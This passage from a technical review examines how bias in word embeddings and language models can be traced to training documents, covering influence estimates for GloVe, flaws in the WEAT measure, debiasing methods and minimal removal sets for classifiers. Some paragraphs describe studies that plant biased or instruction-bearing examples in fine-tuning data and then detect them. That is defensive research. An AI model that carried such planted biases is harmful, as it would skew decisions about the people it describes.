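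Brunet and colleagues removed many articles at once. They ranked every article by its estimated differential bias and took sets from both ends of the ranking, so that removing a set should either lower or raise the bias score. The sets held 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 articles for Wikipedia, and 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 for the *New York Times*. With two corpora and two bias tests, that made 40 targeted sets, to which they added 36 sets of randomly chosen articles. For each set, they averaged the estimates from the ten original embeddings. They then removed the articles, trained five new embeddings with different seeds, and averaged the actual bias scores.

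### How close the estimates came

The last column below gives $r^2$, the squared correlation between the estimated and real scores for the targeted sets. A value of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line.

| Corpus | Bias test | Effect size before removal (± standard deviation across seeds) | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Science and arts | 0.957 ± 0.150 | 0.986 |
| Wikipedia | Instruments and weapons | 0.108 ± 0.213 | 0.993 |
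| *New York Times* | Science and arts | 1.14 ± 0.124 | 0.995 |
| *New York Times* | Instruments and weapons | 1.32 ± 0.056 | 0.997 |

These figures are far better than the correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they retrained deep networks from scratch, but the GloVe test was easier. Bae and colleagues deleted single examples at random, whereas each $r^2$ here comes from ten sets chosen for their large effects in opposite directions, and such widely spaced points make a high correlation easier to reach. Estimates can also correlate closely with the actual changes and still be the wrong size. When removing a set reversed the sign of the bias, the estimates understated the change, although they still put the sets in the right order.

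As a control, random sets of articles were also removed. Only 2 of the 36 random sets changed the bias significantly at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both were in the instruments test on Wikipedia. Of the 40 targeted sets, 38 changed it significantly, and the two exceptions held just 10 articles each. In the *New York Times*, removing 100 targeted articles changed the bias significantly, but removing 10,000 random ones did not.

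### Would counting words have done as well?

Brunet and colleagues tested whether simple counts would find the same articles as the estimates, which require a trained embedding and some matrix algebra. They used *positive pointwise mutual information*. For each pair of words, this is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than their separate frequencies would predict, with negative values set to zero. A word's row of these values can serve as its vector, so WEAT can be applied without any training. Across 2,000 random choices of test words, WEAT scores from these counts correlated with those from GloVe at an $r^2$ of 0.725, which makes counting a serious alternative.

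They let each method choose Wikipedia articles, removed them, and retrained GloVe ten times. The gender effect size changed as follows.

| Aim | Articles removed | Chosen by counts | Chosen by influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the score | 10 | −4% | −40% |
| | 30 | −23% | −57% |
| | 100 | −50% | −147% |
| | 300 | −67% | −187% |
| Raise the score | 10 | −0.5% | +32% |
| | 30 | +20% | +53% |
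| | 100 | +15% | +79% |
| | 300 | +47% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the bias changed sign. This happened with 100 articles chosen by the influence estimates, but not with 300 chosen by the counts. The rises level off because, with two lists of eight target words, the effect size cannot exceed about 1.94, which is roughly twice the Wikipedia starting value.

### Do the same articles matter to other embeddings?

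The estimates come from GloVe's own equations, so the articles they identify might affect bias only in GloVe. Brunet and colleagues checked this with word2vec, another widely used embedding method. They used a variant that learns by predicting each word from the words around it, without building a co-occurrence table. They removed the 10,000 *New York Times* articles, 0.7% of the corpus, that raised the gender score most according to the GloVe estimates. The effect size in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Word2vec's bias generally changed less than GloVe's, but clearly in the same direction. Its accuracy on word analogies, such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France", did not change significantly, so the removal did no obvious harm to the embedding's general quality.

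They also measured bias without WEAT, using the male and female words to define a gender axis in the GloVe space and recording where the science and arts words fell along it. Removing the targeted articles moved those words in the expected directions.

So more than one algorithm picks up whatever these articles contribute. But both checks reuse the 32 words of the original test, and a score based on other science words might have moved much less. Word2vec may also still have had gender associations despite its score of 0.11. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that WEAT, because it is purely relative, can give a score of zero while the individual words still have such associations.

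### Which articles were they?

Brunet and colleagues list the 50 *New York Times* articles with the largest estimated effects on the gender score, 25 that raise it and 25 that lower it. Most of them make sense. Those that raise the score mainly describe the work of male scientists and engineers, and several are obituaries. The obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory, ranks first, with an estimated contribution of 0.38% of the score. A list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, contributes 0.19%. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" ranks second among the articles that lower the score, at −0.50%. Many others in this group include interviews with female doctors or scientists.

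The 25 articles that raise the bias score most together account for less than 6% of it, and the great majority of the 1.4 million articles have almost no effect.

An article's contribution is also a poor guide to its attitude. "For Women in Astronomy" reports on unequal pay and recognition, but it lowers the score because it mentions women and astronomy together. The article that lowers the score most, at −0.52%, is about the risks of hormone therapy, and three more of the 25 have "estrogen" in their titles. These articles presumably use female words near research vocabulary to describe patients rather than scientists, a distinction GloVe cannot make.

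Some articles seem to change the score in the wrong direction. "The Guide", a listing of events on Long Island, mentions an astronomy evening held by a group called Woman in Science, yet it raises the score by 0.25%. A report on the sale of the department store Neiman Marcus lowers it by 0.19%. Brunet and colleagues thought that only two or three of the 50 articles were unrelated to the theme. They judged this themselves and describe no blind comparison, so their reading of the articles is weaker evidence than the retraining.

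The most surprising articles on the list contain none of the science or arts test words, only synonyms of them and some of the male or female terms. A search of the archive for "he" near "physics" would therefore miss them. They affect the score only indirectly, through the vectors of words such as "she" and "his".

### Rare words move easily

Thirteen of the 50 titles contain "astronomy" or "astronomer", while one mentions physics and none mentions chemistry. Astronomy is unlikely to be so much more gendered than the other sciences, but "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words. Brunet and colleagues noticed that a large share of the influential articles either dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", the rarest of the female words.

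WEAT takes plain averages, so each word in a list of eight counts for one eighth, however often it occurs. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,720,408 occurrences of "her" and 5,706 of "hers" in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. GloVe fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so the same change has a larger effect on a small count. Removing ten co-occurrences lowers the logarithm by 0.69 if the count was 20, but by only 0.0005 if it was 20,000. A few articles can therefore shift the vector for "hers" a long way, and that vector makes up an eighth of the female list's average.

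In the *New York Times* embeddings, the logarithm of a word's frequency predicted how far the removals changed its position relative to the other test words, with an $r^2$ of 0.828. This helps to explain why removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, changed the sign of the gender effect size, so that the science words leaned towards the female list more than the arts words did.

The reversal reflects the test as much as the newspaper, because Brunet and colleagues selected the articles for their effect on this particular score, and the rare words made the score easy to move. It therefore doesn't establish that the newspaper's gender bias is concentrated in one article out of every 1,400. They describe this sensitivity as a weakness of WEAT that someone could exploit, since a handful of well-chosen documents can change the embeddings of a few rare words and, through them, the whole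 measurement. A fairly easy experiment would help to separate the effect of the test from the bias in the newspaper. One could replace "astronomy" and "hers" with more common words, remove the same 1,000 articles, and see whether the sign still changes.

### Does WEAT measure what is in the text?

Rare words are only part of the trouble. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with both. In an embedding that reproduces these statistics perfectly, the word's vector $w$ has the same inner product with $x$, the vector for "man", as with $y$, the vector for "woman". But WEAT uses cosines, which divide by the lengths of the vectors:

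$$\cos(w,x)-\cos(w,y)=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\|x\|}-\frac{w\cdot y}{\|y\|}\right).$$

When the two inner products are equal and nonzero, this difference is zero only if $x$ and $y$ are equally long. The squared length of a word's vector rises with the logarithm of its frequency, so the two words must also be equally common. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and an inner product of 2 with both words, and that "man", the more common word, has length 5 and "woman" has length 4. The cosines are then 0.4 and 0.5, so WEAT measures a lean of 0.1 towards "woman" even though $w$ leans towards neither word.

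Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this often goes unnoticed in tests of gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. But the same lists also include pronouns, and Valentini and colleagues counted "he" 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times.

Their proof shows that WEAT can report a bias where there is none, but not that it systematically overestimates bias. WEAT compares two lists of target words, so any error that the lists share cancels out. The remaining error could exaggerate a real bias or hide one.

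Their other argument concerns the effect size. With one target word in each list, it is always 2 or −2, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. "Door" comes out as more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female if they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size and a p-value of zero. With eight words in each list, the score is not always extreme, but it still doesn't show how large the associations are, because it is divided by the standard deviation. Halving every association would leave the effect size unchanged.

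Valentini and colleagues found a similar problem by experiment, using the same male and female words as Brunet and colleagues. They shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, and trained embeddings on the result. Common words were still closer to the male words, and in GloVe rare words were closer to the female words. A difference in frequency between the science and arts lists could therefore produce part of a WEAT score by itself.

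Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained embeddings with 32 different seeds and scored words by three common rules. Most words scored consistently across seeds, with more exceptions among rare words. But the three rules often disagreed about the same word, so tracing a different measure might lead to different articles.

A recent correction to WEAT has mixed implications for the results above. Word vectors tend to crowd into some directions of the space, which distorts cosines. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) rescaled the space so that the vectors spread evenly, then repeated ten WEAT tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Word2vec lost significance on the science and arts test, which casts some doubt on the drop from 1.35 to 0.11, although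 Ono and colleagues used vectors trained on a different news corpus. GloVe's results were more stable, and only one of the ten changed status, a test of race.

Training can amplify the bias in a text, so even a perfect measure would not find all of an embedding's bias in the documents. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how gendered words are in the text of Wikipedia with how gendered they become in a skip-gram embedding, using their own measure, which does not divide by the length of each word's vector. For 200 neutral words, the average hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. Differential bias counts any such amplification as part of a document's contribution. This is correct for predicting the effect of removing the document, but it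 may overstate how much bias a reader would find in it.

### How certain is a WEAT score?

WEAT's significance test reassigns the target words to the two lists at random and checks how often the gap is larger than the real one. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that this treats averages as raw data, and show that simulated data without any bias can easily give similar results. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the test ignores how many co-occurrences each vector is based on, so an association from five sentences counts as much as one from five million.

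Vallebueno and colleagues address this second objection with a method called GloVe-V. It relies on the same frozen constants as the tracing method, which make each word vector the solution of a weighted regression. The standard theory of regression then gives the uncertainty of the vector as a covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2\left(\sum_j f(X_{ij})\,u_j u_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the row. The sum runs over the words that occur near word $i$ and equals half the block $H_i$ from the tracing method. A rare word has few neighbours and small counts, so its sum is small and its uncertainty is large. One can put an interval around a WEAT score by drawing new vectors from these distributions many times and computing the score for each draw.

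Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to a corpus of twentieth-century American English. A test that links male and female names to career and family had a higher effect size than the tests for mathematics and arts and for science and arts. The difference was statistically significant for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001) but not for science and arts (p = 0.11), so the data do not show whether the career and family bias is stronger than the science and arts bias.

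Leaving rare words out of the lists would make the scores steadier, but can also introduce error. In the same corpus, Vallebueno and colleagues measured how close Asian surnames lie to words that describe people as outsiders, such as "bizarre". The bias appeared stronger when they used more frequent surnames, probably because the most frequent ones belong to historical figures such as Mao. They prefer to keep the rare names and accept a wider interval.

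A GloVe-V interval could not have predicted the reversal in the *New York Times*, because it measures the noise from sparse counts in a fixed corpus, and Brunet and colleagues changed the corpus, choosing articles for their effect. Vallebueno and colleagues therefore recommend removing documents to find out how much a result depends on particular texts, and using GloVe-V to test the result's significance. For "astronomy" and "hers", both methods would probably reveal the same weakness, since a vector based on few co-occurrences is both uncertain and easy to change.

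## Can tracing bias to data reduce it, and does it carry over to newer models?

Brunet and colleagues lowered a bias score by deleting the articles that raised it most, including accurate obituaries of astronomers. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) keeps every document but changes how much each one counts.

### Reweighting documents instead of deleting them

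McGovern's method, Source-Critical GloVe, takes its name from source criticism, the practice in the humanities of judging how reliable a source is. It starts with an ordinary GloVe embedding and an estimate $\beta_k$ of each document's differential bias, which McGovern gets from the fast bias-gradient approximation of Brunet and colleagues. A program then goes through the corpus and adjusts the table of co-occurrence counts for each document in turn:

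$$X' = X - \beta_k X^{(k)}.$$

A document with a differential bias of 0.01 loses 1% of its counts, and one with −0.01 gains 1%. The program estimates a new vector for every WEAT word in the document, using the one-word formula of Brunet and colleagues. They used such vectors only to compute a score, but McGovern stores them in the embedding, so it doesn't need retraining.

On Simple English Wikipedia, the average effect size over ten trials fell 20% for science and arts, from 0.577 to 0.461, and 7% for instruments and weapons, from 1.04 to 0.964. Accuracy on word analogies stayed at around 35%.

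These gains are small compared with those of Brunet and colleagues, who lowered the science and arts score by 40% by deleting just ten well-chosen Wikipedia articles. McGovern's starting values also differ from the 0.957 and 0.108 that Brunet and colleagues measured before any repair, even though the two corpora have the same number of articles. McGovern doesn't explain the difference, doesn't report the spread across the ten trials and leaves significance testing to future work. The steady analogy score offers little reassurance, because the science and arts repair changes at most 32 of the 44,806 word vectors.

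McGovern acknowledges that the repair must be repeated for each set of test words. Someone who wants to reduce gender bias in general would have to know in advance which words will matter.

### Removing a bias or hiding it

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, give a reason to worry about debiasing methods that target a particular measure of bias. They examined two methods that work on the word vectors. One takes a finished embedding and removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The other changes GloVe's loss so that most gender information collects in the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop. Both greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction.

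Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words in the original embedding and had an algorithm sort their repaired vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters still matched the words' original gender with 92.5% accuracy after the first repair and 85.6% after the second, where guessing would give about 50%. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the first repair and 96.5% after the second.

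The repairs fail in this way because they leave most distances between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" may no longer lie closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn from such words alone to prefer men. Gonen and Goldberg also found significant bias in both repaired embeddings when they ran WEAT with first names in place of words like "he" and "she".

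This objection also applies to Source-Critical GloVe, which changes the vectors of the test words and leaves all others, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", unchanged. McGovern cites Gonen and Goldberg but does not report their clustering test.

Deleting documents and retraining has a better chance of breaking up the clusters, because it removes co-occurrences from the text and lets every vector change. But the choice of documents still depends on one score. Articles without any of the 32 test words always stay in the corpus, even if "nurse" appears near "caregiver" in them, so most of the clusters would probably remain. Running the clustering test on embeddings trained before and after a deletion would show whether they do.

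How much of a bias deletion can remove also depends on where in the text the bias lies. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, separate two sources of bias. Words have a direct association if they often occur near each other, like "boat" and "dock", and an indirect one if they share neighbours, like "boat" and "ship". Apsel and Jones repeated ten WEAT tests on 67 million words of web text, using measures of direct and indirect association instead of vectors. Nine of the ten biases were significant in the direct associations and five in the indirect ones.

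For science and arts, the effect size was 1.33 for direct associations and 0.25, which is not significant, for indirect ones. A test that links mental illness with "temporary" and physical illness with "permanent" showed the reverse, with 0.34 for direct associations and 1.71 for indirect ones. The science and arts result is encouraging for tracing because direct associations come from particular passages that someone can find and remove, while an indirect association can exist without any passage that states it.

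However, the science and arts result may understate the role of indirect associations. According to Apsel and Jones, GloVe's word vectors carry indirect associations and its context vectors add the direct ones. Brunet and colleagues used only the word vectors and still measured an effect size of 1.14 in the *New York Times*. The corpus and the indirect measure, whose settings Apsel and Jones tuned by hand, may each explain some of the difference.

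### Tracing bias to single facts

In a knowledge base, the training examples are separate facts instead of documents, which makes tracing more precise. Each fact is a *triple* of two entities and a relation, such as (Marie Curie, profession, chemist). Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, studied part of Freebase, a large public knowledge base, with an embedding method called TransE. TransE gives every entity and relation a vector and tries to make the first two vectors of a true triple add up to the third. The error on a triple $(h, r, t)$ is

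$$\psi(h,r,t) = \lVert h + r - t\rVert^2.$$

A low error means that the embedding treats the fact as likely. Du and colleagues define the gender bias of an occupation $o$ as the average error for women who hold it minus the average error for men:

$$B(o) = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \in \text{women}} \psi(s, \text{profession}, o) - \operatorname*{mean}_{s \in \text{men}} \psi(s, \text{profession}, o).$$

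A positive score means that the embedding links men to the occupation more easily. Engineers score 0.063 and nurses −0.098. The numbers of men and women in an occupation affect its score but don't fully determine it. Freebase lists 1,342 male animators and 235 female ones, yet the score for animators is slightly negative, at −0.017.

Du and colleagues use the influence function to find which triples produce a score. They derive the Hessian of TransE's loss by hand and keep only its diagonal, which is trivial to invert. For singers, about three quarters of the most influential triples directly state someone's profession. Triples about people with many recorded facts have almost no influence, because the other facts keep the person's vector from moving much, as large counts do for common words in GloVe.

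Du and colleagues checked the estimates by removing the 500 to 5,000 most influential triples for an occupation and retraining. Estimated and actual scores correlated above 0.95 for every occupation, though the removed sets were again large and chosen for their effect. For mathematicians and artists, however, the predicted changes were at least three times the real ones, so the estimates are more useful for choosing which triples to remove than for predicting how much the bias will fall.

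Removing these triples reduced the bias far more than removing random ones, which hardly changed it. Du and colleagues also tried adding facts. For each occupation, they invented enough people of the less common gender to halve the gap in numbers, up to a limit of 10,000, and then retrained.

| Occupation | Bias before | Bias after adding people |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| Physicist | 0.022 | 0.002 |
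| Actor | −0.077 | −0.065 |
| Nurse | −0.098 | −0.092 |

The bias almost disappears for physicists but barely changes for nurses, which again shows that the score depends on more than numbers. Both repairs undermine the purpose of a knowledge base, which is to store facts, because one deletes true statements about real people and the other adds people who do not exist. Du and colleagues offer them as illustrations and encourage others to build better methods. Neither result addresses Gonen and Goldberg's criticism, because the same score guided the repairs and measured the improvement.

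### From pretraining text to a language model's answers

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a huge body of general text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers and train it further on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A bias could come from any of these stages.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias about occupations from pretraining data to model responses. They studied OLMo 7B, an open model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. They then collected more than three million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and recorded which gender each response used.

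Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than male ones in Dolma. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from an even split, so one with 75% male words scores 0.25. The average was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the pretrained model's responses, which under-represented women more than Dolma did. Some of this increase may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues discarded responses that mixed male and female words, but a sentence in Dolma could contribute both.

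Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the average to 0.21. Further training on pairs of answers brought it back to 0.25, but this model over-represented women in most occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026) found a similar pattern in the newer OLMo 3. When the model had to assign a gender to a person, it selected female more often than United States labour statistics would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

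Thaler and colleagues call this tracing, but they compare frequencies and do not compute influence. Their results show that the pretrained model and its corpus lean the same way, but do not identify any document that causes the lean. Frequency is an unreliable guide to cause in the later stages, where the example answers used for fine-tuning contained 61% male words and even the preferred answers in the pairs leaned male, yet the resulting model favours women. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers, which leaned male more strongly, taught the model what to avoid. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining.

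In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Starting from saved checkpoints, they repeated a short stretch of early pretraining with edited text. In documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession, they replaced the pronouns of the expected gender with those of the other, leaving the rest of the text and its order unchanged. They repeated each run three times because even identical data gave slightly different models.

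The test sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to pick which person the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentences that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. Swapping the pronouns in training narrowed this gap in both models, for male and for female stereotypes. The pronouns near a profession are therefore one cause of the bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim they are the only one.

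This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. But it concerns a property shared by many documents and does not rank them by influence. It also measures the effect immediately after training on the edited text, so it does not show how much of the effect would last to the end of pretraining.

### A model that goes against its training data

In speech translation, outputs often depart from the frequencies in the training data. The English words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use either "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine). In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in Spanish, French and Italian translations with how often each form occurs in the training data.

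Between 85.5% and 92.1% of the feminine forms the model produced, depending on the language, were less common in the training data than their masculine counterparts, so the model was not simply using the more common form of each term. Conti and colleagues conclude that it learned a general preference for masculine forms, which the sound of the speaker's voice can override. To isolate this preference, they replaced the output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the audio, with zeros. The model then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74 to 81%, although their share in the training data was only 68 to 71%.

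This contradicts Thaler and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Masculine forms are more common for most of the terms, so a model that correctly recognises a woman's voice will usually have to choose the rarer form. The high percentages show that the audio can outweigh the training frequencies, but the model may also have learned a separate preference for each term. A text model that continues a sentence about an unnamed engineer has no voice to go by, so it may rely more on frequency.

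If a model has learned a general masculine default, the bias in "diventato" comes partly from the other masculine forms in the corpus, so deleting the sentences that contain "diventato" would leave much of the bias in place.

### Influence methods and social bias in language models

Very little work from 2025 and 2026 applies influence methods to social bias in language models. Some recent papers with "tracing" or "attribution" in their titles study the model's internals rather than its training data. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) locates the layers that contribute to stereotyped answers, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) looks for neurons that do. Other papers trace training data but study different kinds of bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for human ratings that favour long or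 flattering answers, and *f-INE* (2025) tests its method on planted instructions that make a model negative about named people such as Joe Biden.

The study closest to this question is *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, by Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to predict people's occupations from 10,000 short biographies, to which they had added 150 gender-biased examples. They then collected 50 biased answers and ranked the training examples by *gradient similarity*, the cosine between an example's gradient and the gradient for those answers. This resembles TracIn's score but ignores the gradients' lengths.

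The 100 highest-ranked examples included 61 planted ones for Llama and 67 for Gemma. Ranking by a general-purpose text embedding found 50 planted examples. Pan and colleagues removed the 100 examples, retrained the model and measured how much more often it recognised male physicians as physicians than female ones.

| Training data | Gap in Llama-3-8B | Gap in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No planted examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
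| All 150 planted examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After removing 100 by gradient similarity | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After removing 100 by text embedding | 0.28 | 0.04 |

For Gemma, the repair removed the whole effect of the planted examples, even though more than half of them remained. For Llama, it removed only a sixth of the effect. In the last row, removing 50 biased examples and 50 others nearly doubled the gap in Llama. That should not happen, which is a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. Pan and colleagues think that losing harmless examples hurt the model's understanding of the task, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the increase, and the table doesn't show how large that variation is.

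Gradient similarity may also detect something other than bias. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that gradient similarity in language models depends more on the format of an answer than on the content of the task. Every answer in the biography experiment is an occupation, so format can't separate planted examples from ordinary ones. But if the planted examples and the 50 biased answers tend to name the same few occupations, the method could find many of the planted examples by the shared answer alone. One could test this by ranking ordinary biographies with those occupations and seeing how many score equally high.

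Planted examples are also easier to find than natural bias, because they come from one source and push in one direction. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the harder problem of tracing natural bias, though the habit they study is harmless. When asked thirty times for a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model named the monarch every time. They found 1,590 such fixed preferences and searched the model's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples for possible sources by matching words rather than estimating influence. They traced only a small fraction of the preferences to a single example.

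Many preferences predated the fine-tuning. Of those that best survived rewording of the question, 62% matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21% of those that survived least. Further fine-tuning for variety also removed fewer of the preferences that survived rewording. If social biases behave the same way, the examples worth finding are mostly in the pretraining corpus. Nobody has yet traced a language model's social bias to individual pretraining documents and confirmed the result by retraining without them.

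## How few training examples must be removed to flip a classifier's decision?

Removing documents from the corpus changes a bias score gradually, but a classifier's decision either flips or stays the same. The *minimal removal set* of a prediction is the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would change that prediction. Its size measures how robust the decision is. If the set contains three examples out of ten thousand, a slightly different collection of data would have produced the opposite decision, whereas a decision that takes two thousand removals to flip would have survived the loss of any small part of the data.

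### Findings that depend on a few households

Economists raised this question before machine learning researchers did. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked whether dropping a small fraction of a study's data would overturn its conclusion. This matters because surveys always miss some people, and not at random, and because policymakers apply the results to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied.

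One of their cases is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. In the full data, access to credit lowered a household's business profit by an estimated $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

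The single-household result is less alarming than it sounds, because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero and its sign meant little. A much firmer estimate comes from Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to offer public health insurance to low-income adults. Coverage raised the share of people who rated their health as better than poor by 9.9 percentage points, more than five standard errors above zero. Dropping 155 respondents, or 0.66% of the sample, brought the estimate slightly below zero, and dropping 219 made it significantly negative.

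A precise estimate can be this fragile even without outliers. For example, a million measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 might have an average of 0.02. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero. But the highest 1% of the measurements average about 2.7, and without them the overall average falls to about −0.007. More data would shrink the standard error but would not change the effect of dropping the top 1%. Broderick and colleagues show that, for a wide class of estimates, fragility depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. They advise researchers to expect fragile findings to hold less generally, but do not advise discarding them.

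### Searching without retraining

Retraining the model once for each possible set of removed examples is infeasible, so Broderick and colleagues use the influence function to estimate the effect of dropping each data point, then add up the largest effects. Yang and colleagues independently developed a similar method for text classifiers.

Their classifiers are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, for which the influence function is fairly dependable. The input is either a count of the words in a text or a vector from BERT, an older language model. The output is the probability that the text belongs to one of two classes, and the decision depends on whether this probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. The estimated change in the probability $f$ for a test text $x_t$ when training example $z_i$ is absent is

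$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is the earlier formula with the gradient of the predicted probability in place of the gradient of the test loss. The simpler of their two algorithms then works as follows:

1. Estimate $\Delta_i$ for every training example.
2. Sort the examples so that those that push the probability hardest towards the threshold come first.
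3. Add the effects to the current probability, one after another, until the total crosses the threshold. Return the examples used so far.
4. If the total never crosses the threshold, report that no set was found.

Suppose the probability is 0.62, the threshold is 0.5, and the three strongest effects are −0.05, −0.04 and −0.04. The running total falls to 0.57, 0.53 and then 0.49, so three removals are enough. No pair would be enough, because even the two strongest effects add up to only −0.09. If effects really added up like this, the algorithm would always find a smallest possible set.

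The effects of removing examples are not quite additive, because removing one changes how much the others matter. The second algorithm partly accounts for this. It updates the parameters as if the three examples were gone, estimates their effects again, and looks for a smaller set among them. If the new estimates are −0.07, −0.06 and −0.05, removing the first two is enough to bring the probability to 0.49, so the algorithm drops the third from the set. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. It searches only within the first set, so it cannot add an example that the first pass missed.

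### Sets found and flips confirmed

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five tasks, each with between 6,920 and 18,000 training texts. The algorithms only estimate whether removing a set would flip a prediction, so the researchers checked each estimate by removing the set and retraining the model. The percentages below are shares of all test texts. Both algorithms find a set for the same test texts because they share the first pass.

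| Task | Features | Set found | Flip confirmed, one pass | Flip confirmed, repeated passes | Average size, one pass | Average size, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Word counts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| | BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| | BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | Word counts | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
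| | BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| | BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets | Word counts | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| | BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

For film reviews with word counts, removing almost every set flipped the prediction. For tweets with BERT features, about a quarter of the sets from repeated passes failed to flip it. Yang and colleagues prefer repeated passes because they produce much smaller sets, but these sets did not flip more predictions than the larger ones in any row of the table, and they flipped fewer in most. A set trimmed until it only just crosses the threshold leaves no margin for error in the estimates.

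The average of 151 film reviews is 2.2% of the training set, but set sizes varied widely, and for many test texts removing a few dozen examples was enough to flip the prediction. Set size was related to the model's confidence, but some confident predictions also had small sets, so set size gives information beyond the predicted probability.

Removing enough training data could flip almost any prediction, so the low figures for essays do not show that the other 90% of grades could not be flipped. The straight-line estimates stop being accurate long before that much data is removed. Broderick and colleagues similarly warn that when their own method finds no set, one can conclude at most that no *small* set exists. Even that conclusion turned out to be too strong, because a small set can exist when the method finds none.

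### Small sets that the estimates miss

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found cases in plain linear regression where removing a small set of data points reverses the result, but the usual methods fail to find that set. In a regression of price on swimming pool size for 340 houses in Ames, Iowa, removing three houses changes the slope from $208 per square foot to −$7. Neither adding up influence estimates nor adding up the exact effects of deleting each house on its own found a set that reversed the slope. Both methods also failed on a dataset of 65,539 mouse brain cells, where removing 172 cells reverses the relation between two genes.

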